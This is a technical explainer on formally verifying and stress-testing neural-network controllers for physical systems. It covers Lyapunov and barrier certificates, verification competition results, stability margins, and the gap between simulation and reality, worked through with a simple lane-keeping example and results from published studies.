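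A barrier function proves that the vehicle stays safe, but not that it returns to the middle. The controller u = −0.1x passes the same three tests, although it only cancels the plant's drift and so leaves the vehicle wherever it starts. The earlier controller that steers the wrong way beyond 1 also passes, because the certificate covers only starts between −1 and 1.

### Lyapunov functions

Finding a Lyapunov function proves that the loop settles at a target state. For a system that moves in steps, Li, Zhong and colleagues require the function, V, to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and to decrease at every step unless the system is already at the target. V works like a height, with the target at the lowest point.

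For the lane controller, V(x) = x² meets the conditions because it is zero only in the middle of the lane and each step reduces it to 0.81x². This 19% reduction per step also limits the convergence time, so a vehicle that starts at 1 is within 0.1 of the middle after 22 steps. Without a minimum rate of decrease, the vehicle would still converge but could take arbitrarily long.

If the correction can be off by 0.01, V no longer decreases everywhere. For example, a vehicle at x = 0.05 could move to 0.055. V is certain to decrease only when the vehicle is more than 0.1 from the middle. The proof therefore shows that the vehicle gets as close as we like to the band within 0.1 of the middle, and that it stays in the band once inside, but not that it converges to the middle. This distance of 0.1 matches the limit in the table of accumulated errors.

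Checking that V decreases throughout a region doesn't prove convergence from every state in that region, because the system might leave it. Suppose a system has two variables, V = x² + y², and a verifier has checked all states with x and y between −1 and 1. A step from (1, 1) to (1.3, 0) reduces V from 2 to 1.69, but takes the system outside the checked region, where V might not keep decreasing. The certificate is valid for starting states with V ≤ 1. These form a disk that fits inside the square, and the system can't leave the disk without increasing V. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore have the verifier check the condition only inside such a region. A check of the whole surrounding box would often fail even when a valid certificate exists.

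The inequality has to hold at every point of the region, which sampling can't establish. For the lane controller, the decrease in V is 0.19x², which is the square of 0.436x and therefore never negative. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) builds on a method that looks for such sums of squares automatically, although the computation needed for its basic form grows quickly with the number of variables. The method also requires polynomials, and most neural networks aren't polynomials. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead use the network verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the whole expression, including the controller, the plant and V.

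Someone has to find a suitable function first, and researchers often train a second neural network for this. A check may fail because the function is unsuitable, even if the controller is sound. For example, u = −2x sends the lane vehicle from x to −0.9x, so it overshoots but still converges, and V = x² proves it. A function that equals x² for positive x and 4x² for negative x would fail the check, because its value rises from 1 to 3.24 when the vehicle moves from 1 to −0.9.

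### When an open-loop proof is enough

An open-loop proof can make the loop safe if the property comes from an analysis of the plant. To keep the lane vehicle between −1 and 1, any correction is acceptable as long as 1.1x + u is also between −1 and 1. This gives a range of permitted actions for each position:

−1 − 1.1x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.1x.

If a verifier proves that the network's action is in this range for every x from −1 to 1, the vehicle never leaves that interval of x. At x = 1, the correction must be −0.1 or lower, and the lane controller gives −0.2. A network can therefore differ from u = −0.2x by up to 0.1 without putting the vehicle in danger.

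Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turned this idea into a general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state, and a mathematical proof that the plant stays safe forever under any controller that follows the rule. Their method translates the rule into a property of the network, and a verifier checks whether the network satisfies it. The network can be trained for other aims, such as comfort or low energy use, as long as it stays within the envelope.

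One application of the method is a cruise control that follows another car. The system has to be safe however long the trip is, so a guarantee for a few seconds is of little use. The method also proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios of a vertical collision avoidance system, and mapped the regions of failure in others. The closed-loop tools in the comparison couldn't give unlimited-time guarantees because of approximation errors. The drawback is that the method needs a proven envelope to begin with. Engineers can often adapt one from earlier work on well-studied problems such as aircraft collision avoidance, but there may be none for a new robot.

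### What the tools can verify

Closed-loop tools have their own annual comparison, part of an event called ARCH-COMP. Five tools took part in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) and four in 2026 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), on the same twelve benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs, and the runs last between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The four returning tools had essentially the same results as in 2025, apart from some large gains in speed. The table gives five of the 2026 results.

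| System | State variables | Length of run | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools verified it |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | CORA verified it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found violations |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA verified it after cutting each starting range to 40% |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool verified it |

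The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a control loop is to verify. The docking controller has only four variables, but both of its results were inconclusive, although simulations suggest that it is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute these failures to the nonlinear safety rule, which allows higher speeds further from the target. For the pole on a cart, they suspect the control frequency, since the controller acts every 0.02 seconds.

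The range of starting states matters as much as the verification result. For the pole on a cart, cutting each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width leaves less than 3% of the original starting states. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only after each of its six starting ranges was shrunk to a hundredth of its original width. Even the full ranges can be tiny. In a benchmark about steering a small vehicle to a goal roughly ten units away, all runs start within a square 0.05 units wide.

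The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a controller from ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Controllers' names can be misleading, however. In 2026, three tools found violations by the double-pendulum controller called "more robust", and two of those tools verified the one called "less robust". The tools checked the "more robust" controller against tighter limits, so the results don't show which controller is better.

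A violation is not always caused by the network either. In one benchmark for a vertical collision avoidance system, an aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and has to stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. When the aircraft starts out descending at 28.5 feet per second, all three tools applied to this case found violations. But even with the strongest climb the benchmark allows, an aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder is only 97.5 feet above it after two seconds, so no controller could have prevented the violation. At that point the aircraft are still more than 20 seconds from meeting horizontally, so the violation isn't a collision.

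At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on how hard the pilot accelerates. The system advises a climb or descent, and the pilot chooses an acceleration within a permitted range. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system for a pilot who always picks the middle of the range, but found violations for one who always picks the worst value.

A closed-loop result also depends on how the model represents time. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and three tools verified that the network meets the specification under this timing. A fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and the same network then violates the specification. Akinwande and colleagues used a third version of the benchmarks, in which the motion also proceeds in discrete steps. Random runs indicated that four of the twelve specifications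 fail in this version. For continuous motion, ARCH-COMP tools had verified three of these four, including the one for the single pendulum, and had found violations only for the airplane. CLIPPER verified six of the eight specifications that appeared to hold in the discrete version, and no tool in the comparison could verify the other two, for the quadrotor and the docking.

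## How much can the controlled system change before control fails?

A stability margin is how much a control loop's gain or timing can change before the loop becomes unstable. Closed-loop proofs usually start from a model of the plant, and a margin describes how wrong that model can be in one particular way. It concerns only stability, meaning that the system settles back at its target after a small disturbance, so a vehicle with a stable steering loop can still leave its lane while returning to the middle.

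### Gain, delay and phase margins

The gain margin is the range of factors k by which the controller's action can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. A weak motor makes k smaller than 1, and an unexpectedly strong one makes it larger. With the lane controller u = −0.2x, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.2k)x(t).

The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0.5 and 10.5. Below 0.5, the corrections are too weak to cancel the vehicle's own drift. Above 10.5, each correction overshoots so far that the vehicle ends up further from the middle on the other side.

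The delay margin is the largest delay at which the loop remains stable. If the controller reacts to the position from one step ago, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.2k·x(t−1), and the range of k that keeps it stable shrinks to between 0.5 and 5.

| Delay | Values of k for which the loop is stable |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 to 10.5 |
| One step | 0.5 to 5 |
| Two steps | 0.5 to 2.96 |
| Five steps | 0.5 to 1.20 |
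| Six steps | 0.5 to 0.97 |

At the normal gain of k = 1, the loop tolerates five steps of delay but not six. It also tolerates a fourfold gain with no delay, but a fourfold gain combined with a two-step delay makes it unstable. A margin for one kind of change therefore holds only if nothing else changes.

Engineers who analyse loops by frequency usually report a phase margin instead of a delay margin. They treat signals as sums of waves. A phase change shifts a wave by a fraction of its cycle, with 360° being a full cycle. The lane loop has a phase margin of 55°. The critical wave takes 38 steps per cycle, so 55° is a delay of 5.8 steps, which is why the loop fails at six.

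### The disk margin

Real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes a loop that tolerates either a gain of up to 3.6 times the normal one or a phase change of up to 29° alone, but becomes unstable when a 23% gain increase is combined with a 23° phase lag.

The disk margin covers such combinations. It multiplies the loop by a complex number f, whose size is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. In its balanced form, which allows equal relative increases and decreases in gain, the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every

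f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2) with |δ| < α.

For the lane controller, α is 2/3. This disk allows the gain alone to vary between 0.5 and 2, the phase alone to vary by up to 37°, or many combinations of smaller changes in both. The upper gain limit of 2 is far below 10.5 because a balanced disk lets the gain rise only by the same factor as it can fall, and the loop can't tolerate less than half the normal gain.

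Seiler and colleagues also show that a small simultaneous change in gain and phase can destabilize a loop with apparently comfortable margins of 45° in phase and 0.2 to 2.1 in gain. They say that traditional hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this problem, but that automated optimization over a rich class of controllers can improve the separate gain and phase margins while making the combined margin worse. Training a neural network is this kind of optimization, so good gain and phase margins are weaker evidence of robustness for a learned controller than for a traditional one.

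Similarly, in plants with several actuators, changing one actuator's gain at a time overstates robustness, because several gains may change together.

### Doyle's example

If the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic and the controller measures every state exactly, the optimal controller in continuous time is guaranteed to tolerate any gain above half the normal one and phase changes of up to 60°. In practice, controllers usually have to estimate some states from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margins are guaranteed in that case.

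The proof is a counterexample with two states, both of which grow if left alone. The sensor measures one of them, with noise, and the control acts on the other. The optimal controller therefore contains a model of the plant, which it uses to estimate what it can't measure. That model assumes the normal gain. If q is the penalty on errors in the state and σ is the strength of the disturbances, the loop is unstable whenever the true gain exceeds the normal one by more than the fraction

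1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Both d and f are at least 4, so no choice of q and σ allows an increase of more than 6.25%. With q and σ both at 1,000, the limit is 0.09%. Penalizing errors more heavily or assuming stronger disturbances shrinks the margin towards zero here, even though either change might seem to make the controller safer.

The example depends on a single disturbance pushing both of the plant's states at once. If the disturbance instead enters only through the control input, and the designer assumes that it is very strong, the optimal controller for the same plant recovers almost all of the margin it would have with perfect measurements. The example therefore shows that an optimal controller can be fragile, not that every one is.

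### The same problem in reinforcement learning

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) turned Doyle's example into a learning problem in which the reward is the negative of the cost. The learning algorithm tried 100,000 random settings of a four-parameter controller and kept the one with the highest reward. It had no access to the plant's equations, but Venkataraman and Seiler used them to calculate each reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulations.

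| Controller | Cost | Tolerated gain | Tolerated phase change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Found by reward search | 148,900 | 0.9626 to 1.0059 | 0.396° |

The learned controller's cost is only 8% above the optimum, but an actuator 0.6% stronger than expected would make the control loop unstable. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that such a controller could fail when it moves from a simulator to a real device, when the device ages, or when a manufacturer installs it on other robots of the same type.

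A high reward doesn't imply a good margin because the reward measures performance on the plant used in training, while the margin depends on performance on slightly different plants. The lane vehicle shows this even with a perfect sensor. The controller u = −1.1x has the highest return if the reward penalizes only distance from the middle, but a single step of delay makes its loop unstable. The controller u = −0.2x has a much lower return, but its loop remains stable with up to five steps of delay.

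Controllers with similar rewards can also have very different margins, so comparing rewards does not show which controller has the larger margin. In a second example, a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, Venkataraman and Seiler ran the search 100 times. The resulting controllers had costs between 0.0076 and 0.0087, close to the optimum of 0.0072. The smallest of their disk margins allows the gain to rise by 1.2%, and the largest allows 39.6%.

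Reward and stability don't always conflict. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) studies a neural controller for a plant with one state and finds that training quickly increases the stability margin when it starts small. But the paper defines this margin as 1 minus the size of the factor by which the loop multiplies the state at each step. The margin is 0.1 for u = −0.2x and 1 for u = −1.1x, even though the second controller can't tolerate any delay.

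### Training for a larger margin

The obvious remedy is to vary the plant during training, but the kind of variation matters. In Doyle's example, training with stronger random disturbances reduces the margins. Disturbances act on the plant from outside and, unlike a change in gain, do not alter how it responds to the controller.

Venkataraman and Seiler therefore multiplied the controller's actions during training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. A controller that becomes unstable at a gain of 1.1 then gets a very low reward whenever the factor is that high, so the search tends to reject it. They tested values of b up to 0.5, with 100 searches for each. In both examples, raising b increased the disk margin but worsened performance. An engineer can use b to trade performance for robustness, but b isn't a certified margin. The search tests only the factors it samples, so someone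 still has to compute the margin of the finished controller.

*Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a motor whose electrical lag is missing from the design model. Even when this lag is quite short, keeping the loop stable requires a significantly slower response.

### Measuring margins by experiment

If no usable model exists, engineers can estimate margins by changing the gain or delay until the loop fails. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) proposes this method for a neural autopilot because classical linear analysis is hard to apply to it.

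Turchetta and colleagues made such experiments part of training. Their controllers had to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm. To estimate the delay margin, they ran a binary search over delays and counted a delay as tolerable if the pendulum was still balanced after four to five seconds in all five runs. Some controllers passed these short tests but failed longer ones.

Training in simulation produced five controllers for each of three methods, and each controller ran five times on the real pendulum. The controllers were linear with four parameters, not neural networks.

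| Training objective | Failed runs, standard pendulum | Failed runs, with 2 g added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 84% |
| Reward and gain margin | 0% | 0% |

Both margins helped, but training for the delay margin gave little protection against the extra weight. Turchetta and colleagues suspect that the gain margin did better partly because its estimates were less noisy.

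Two controllers were also trained directly on the hardware, one for reward alone and one for both reward and gain margin. With 9 g added, the controller trained only for reward failed in all five runs, while the other never failed. With 5 g added and noise in the motor and sensors, neither failed, but the controller trained for both had the lower average reward.

### Margins of a network hold near one point

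Gain and phase margins come from the theory of linear systems. To apply them to a neural network, engineers usually linearize it, which means replacing it with its slope at the target state. The resulting margins hold only near that state.

For example, the one-neuron network u = −0.2 tanh(x) has a slope of −0.2 at zero, so its gain margin is again 0.5 to 10.5. But its correction can never exceed 0.2, while the plant's outward drift grows with distance, so a vehicle that starts more than 1.92 from the middle never returns. If the gain falls to 0.6, which is inside the margin, the vehicle returns only if it starts within 0.79 of the middle. At gains just above 0.5, the loop is still stable according to the linear analysis, but the vehicle returns only from very close to the middle.

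A margin for a network should therefore come with a region of starting states. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) computed such regions for a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The effect of each action could differ from the command by up to 25%, which includes any gain from 0.75 to 1.25.

| Method | Area of certified region (rad · rad/s) | Total computing time |
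|---|---|---|
| Older method based on matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Same controller, checked with α,β-CROWN | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Controller and certificate trained further | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from the verifier, since the first two rows are for the same controller. The final region is 10.2 times as large as the older method's. The abstract's figure of "up to 78×" comes from a separate test with outside disturbances and doesn't measure tolerance of gain changes.

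### Small-gain and Lipschitz arguments

A small-gain argument can cover changes that are nonlinear or vary over time. It treats the change as a separate block in the loop. If the block amplifies signals by at most a factor of c, the rest of the loop amplifies them by at most a factor of g, and cg is less than 1, then the loop is stable.

For the lane controller, let w(t) be the change's effect on the next position, so that x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t). As in the previous section, a constant error eventually moves the vehicle by ten times its size, so g is 10. The loop therefore tolerates any change whose effect is always less than a tenth of the vehicle's distance from the middle. This gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for the gain, but the true range is 0.5 to 10.5. The calculated upper limit is too low because the argument uses only the size of a change, so a push towards the middle counts as a push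 away from it.

To apply the argument to a neural network, researchers use its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this constant bounds the network's gain, so a tight estimate can help certify a loop. But the constant alone can't certify the lane vehicle, because it is 0.2 for both u = −0.2x and the wrong-sign controller, u = +0.2x.

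One solution is to compare the network with a controller that is known to work, such as u = −0.2x. If the network outputs zero at x = 0 and its difference from that controller has a Lipschitz constant below 0.1, the vehicle converges to the middle. A fixed limit on the size of the difference doesn't prove convergence.

The condition can be very hard to meet. In the experiments in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), the Lipschitz constant of the difference was generally orders of magnitude above the permitted value. The paper's method still proved stability, including for some very small networks.

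A constant that holds only in a limited region is often smaller, which makes the proof easier. But the proof must then show that the loop never leaves that region, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) does for bounded perturbations. *Neural-ESO* (2026) applies small-gain inequalities to a network combined with an observer, which estimates what the sensors don't measure. It proves that the errors eventually stay within a bound, but not that they disappear.

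### Building the margin into the controller

Designers can restrict training to controllers with the required margin instead of checking it afterwards. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) alternate between a training step that raises the reward and a correction that returns the network to a set with a proven disk margin. Their chosen margin allows the gain alone to be multiplied by anything from 0.70 to 1.43, or the phase alone to shift by 20°. The proof bounds each neuron's behaviour over its whole range, so for a linear plant the guarantee isn't limited to states near the target.

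The test system was a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, with a maximum possible reward of 4,000. Networks trained without the guaranteed margin reached about 3,000, the network with it reached about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee reached about 1,500. Requiring the margin reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still earned about 50% more than the linear controller.

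The guarantee applies to a simpler model with a rigid rod. The experiment doesn't show that the margin covers the flexible rod. The simulation also capped the force at 20 newtons, a limit the certified model doesn't include.

Another approach is to add a network to a controller that already works. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) adds one to a flight controller to improve its tracking while keeping the original's stability and robustness. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) describes networks that preserve the stability of an already stable plant whatever values their parameters take, so training can stop at any moment without leaving an unstable controller. This guarantee relies on a model of the plant inside the controller, so the paper also gives conditions on how far the real plant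 may differ from the model.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), most learning methods designed for delays improve performance in experiments but have no formal stability guarantee, and guarantees for delays that vary at random are still an open problem.

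## Do results from a model or simulator hold for the real machine?

A result from a model or simulator holds for the real machine only if the difference between the two is too small to change the conclusion. A stability margin allows for errors in gain or timing, but a simulator can also be wrong about tyres, sensors, lighting and pedestrians, all at once. The most direct way to measure how much these errors matter is to run the same tests in simulation and in reality.

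### From simulation to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues examined this question with a full-sized self-driving car. They built a detailed simulated copy of a test site in California and chose one situation, in which the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates in the middle and then walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian at all times, so the robustness score is the smallest distance between the two centres during the run, minus 2.5 m.

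Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 crossings, of which 2% violated the specification. They chose seven to test on a track, where a real car made 23 runs as a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two of the seven (F1 and F2) had failed in simulation. Three (M1, M2 and M3) had passed, but the researchers called them marginally safe because their settings were close to those of failed crossings. The other two (S1 and S2) were robustly safe, meaning that crossings with similar settings were all safe too.

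| Case | Score in simulation | Scores on the track, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.92, −0.26, −0.06, 0.74 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 5.55, 5.98, 11.88 |
| M3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.23, 3.86 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 5.35, 6.00 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 |

Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 were safe. The simulator was therefore a good guide to which tests were worth running. This matters because setting up the equipment alone took eight people half a day. Most crossings picked at random would have passed in simulation.

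The simulated score was a much worse guide to how safe a passing case was. M3 scored 3.35 in simulation, more than the robustly safe S1, yet in one track run the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy's centre, a very near miss. M1 had the lowest positive score in simulation, but both of its track runs were comfortably safe. Fremont and colleagues had classed M3 as marginal because similar crossings failed, and that classification was a better warning than M3's score. M3 had only three track runs, so this could be luck.

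The score also did not rank the violations by severity. The collision scored −0.44, while a run of F2 without a collision scored −0.92. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre but its side is 0.95 m away, so a pedestrian beside the car can be closer to its centre than one hit by the front bumper.

Even if the 15 runs had been independent draws from one population, a single failure would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 0.2% and 32%. The runs weren't independent draws, because the researchers picked the cases deliberately and repeated them. They also left out a group of crossings that failed in simulation with late-starting pedestrians, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

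The car ran version 3.5 of Apollo, an open-source driving system, which was released in January 2019 and was the newest version the hardware supported. Replaying the recordings suggested that in four of the six unsafe runs the planner had switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, which ended in a collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the impact. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Current software may make none of these mistakes, so the failure rates are weak evidence about driving systems in 2026.

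### When a simulated score carries over

Conformance describes how far apart the runs of two systems can be when both receive the same inputs. If the predicates measure distances, the scores of two runs can't differ by more than the distance between the runs. So if the simulated run's score is larger than that distance, the real run is guaranteed to satisfy the specification too.

The simulated lane vehicle that starts at 0.8 has a score of 0.121. Suppose the real vehicle drifts slightly faster, with a coefficient of 1.12 instead of 1.1. Over ten steps, the two runs are never more than 0.069 apart. This is less than the simulated score, so the real run must succeed, and its score is 0.052. With a coefficient of 1.15, the runs end up 0.2 apart, which is more than the simulated score, so success is no longer guaranteed. The real run ends at 0.479 and fails, although a large distance doesn't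 always mean failure.

Comparing two runs moment by moment can exaggerate the difference. Suppose a car pulls away, drives at 20 m/s and stops, and a second car does exactly the same a tenth of a second later. Their positions differ by up to 2 m, even though the driving is identical. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, therefore use a distance that allows one recording's timeline to stretch and shrink, as long as events stay in the same order. If r(t) is the moment in recording x that corresponds to moment t in recording y, the Skorokhod distance is the smallest value that any choice of r can achieve for

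max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest distance between x(r(t)) and y(t) ).

For the two cars, this distance is at most 0.1. Deshmukh and colleagues proved that if two runs are close by this measure and one satisfies a specification, the other satisfies a slightly relaxed version. For example, if the distance is at most 1 and the simulated car stays at least 3 m from a wall and reaches its goal within 10 seconds, the real car stays at least 2 m from the wall and comes within 1 m of the goal within 11 seconds. Here one second counts the same as one metre, which is again somebody's choice.

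Fremont and colleagues measured this distance for four track runs with accurate GPS records. They simulated each run five times, using the actual pedestrian timings from the track. The average distances between the car's real and simulated paths were 5.05, 5.08, 5.85 and 10.88. The highest simulated score among the seven cases was 3.45, so no score was large enough to carry over to the real car. For a score to carry over at even the smallest of these distances, the simulated car would have had to stay more than 7.55 m from the pedestrian.

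A higher score would not have produced a guarantee either, because the distances are averages over four runs and a guarantee needs an upper limit that holds for every run it covers. The distances also describe only the car, and any difference in the pedestrian's movement would add to them. A delay of a few seconds that is harmless beside a wall can determine whether a car encounters a pedestrian at all.

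Fourteen of the 15 runs could be safe without a guarantee because a guarantee based on conformance has to cover the worst case, in which the entire difference between the simulated and real car brings the real car closer to the pedestrian. On the track, the real car kept further away than the simulated one in 11 of the 15 runs. The largest drop in score was 3.91, in M3.

Part of the gap must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator, rather than from the simulated physics. The simulator is deterministic, yet repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 on average.

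### Looking for an upper limit on the gap

Deshmukh and colleagues also built a tool that searches for inputs that make two models behave as differently as possible. In one case, two models that differed only in the numerical method for solving their equations behaved differently enough to violate a requirement on settling time. Like falsification, this search may miss worse cases, so the largest difference it finds is only a lower limit on how much the models can differ.

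In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) bound the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They compare the two at many sampled states and fit a function that gives an upper limit on the gap for each state and action. They then add allowances for the states between the samples and for the simulator's randomness. A designer can treat the gap as a disturbance within this limit and use the simple model to build a controller that tolerates it.

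The simulator's randomness matters. An earlier method of this kind assumed a deterministic simulator. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran a controller designed that way 1,000 times from the same starting point, the simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their own bound applies only to the simulator's average next state, so a single step can deviate by more than the bound.

Despite the title, the certificate covers only the step from the simple model to the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality. A bound for the step from the simulator to the real machine would need measurements from that machine, and it would hold only under the conditions of those measurements.

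### Simulators can be too kind or too harsh

Simulation can give false confidence in a controller that fails in reality, or raise a false alarm about one that works. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors with the same simulator. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, using two driving systems. The modular system finds obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and then plans a path. The end-to-end system is a neural network, trained on real images, that turns camera images directly into driving commands.

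They repeated the tests in four settings: full simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, a real car that received real sensor data with simulated objects inserted ("mixed reality"), and fully real tests. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles near a curve, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
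| Obstacles near a curve, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the tests with obstacles near a curve, the simulator's results were wrong for both systems, even though the combined totals were close: the systems failed 5 of 13 simulated runs and 4 of 13 real ones. Comparing only these totals would have made the simulator seem excellent. On an easier course, neither system failed in any of the four set-ups, so those results could not be used to find the simulator's faults.

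The researchers could trace the cause for the modular system. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of the sensor's estimates, it passed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality. The failures had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate, with left turns much tighter than the real car's, but this mattered less. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but it still needs a real car and a track. These were also slow indoor tests with few repetitions.

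*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given controller does in each. Nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, but that isn't necessary if the controller performs the same in both environments. However, a small performance gap for one controller may not hold for others. As the table shows, a simulator can be accurate for one system and completely wrong for another in the same room.

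Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, judged simulators by what they were used for. A simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing its cameras or the timing of its hardware.

Studies rarely show how often simulators give the wrong verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 132 compared simulation directly with reality or with matched real data. Only 61 measured more than one of four aspects (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Making simulated images more realistic may not change how the car behaves, and a tiny timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car brakes at the last moment. The review therefore calls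 for matched pairs of simulated and real runs, with separate counts of false confidence and false alarms.

### Proofs that assume the controller knows where it is

A mathematical proof about a control loop depends on a model of the plant and on assumptions about sensing. Many proofs, including the ACAS Xu analysis, assume that the controller knows its true state, but a real controller often has to estimate its state from a camera image.

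Lin, Pinto and Bansal drop this assumption in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025). They let an adversary choose the estimation error at every moment, within fixed bounds, and they compute every state from which the adversary could cause a failure. One of their examples is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds.

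The bounds came from the network's errors on a set of test images. Lin and colleagues proved that the aircraft is safe from its usual starting point with bounds that contained 99.68% of those errors. At 99.7%, the proof failed, and the method found a sequence of errors that would take the aircraft off the runway. Other settings of the same controller remained safe at 99.7%.

The 99.68% applies to single images, so it isn't the probability of a safe run. At ten images a second, for example, 20 seconds of taxiing involves 200 images. If the errors were independent, 47% of such runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. Most of those runs might still be safe, since one large error is much milder than the worst error at every moment, but the proof doesn't cover them. The test images also came from a flight simulator, so the bounds may be too narrow for a real camera on a wet runway.

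In some cases the size of the error can be predicted well enough to be useful. Lin and colleagues also simulated a lunar rover whose position estimate gets steadily worse in the dark until the rover turns on its headlights. For each state, they calculated how long the rover could safely drive with its headlights off, which saves energy while keeping the safety guarantee. Running 10,000 random simulations from each state missed many of the unsafe states that the calculation found.

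### Learned models of the camera image

Bounding the estimation error removes the need to specify which images the camera can produce. The alternative is to model the images. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition did this by connecting an image generator to the input of a taxiing controller.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses images into a few numbers and the other rebuilds the images from them. They then attach the second network to the front of a driving controller. The verifier α,β-CROWN checks the combined network over whole regions of those numbers. It can prove, for example, that the controller steers left for every image the second network produces from a region that represents left turns.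 Training on altered copies of the images extends the method to changes in brightness, rotation and motion blur.

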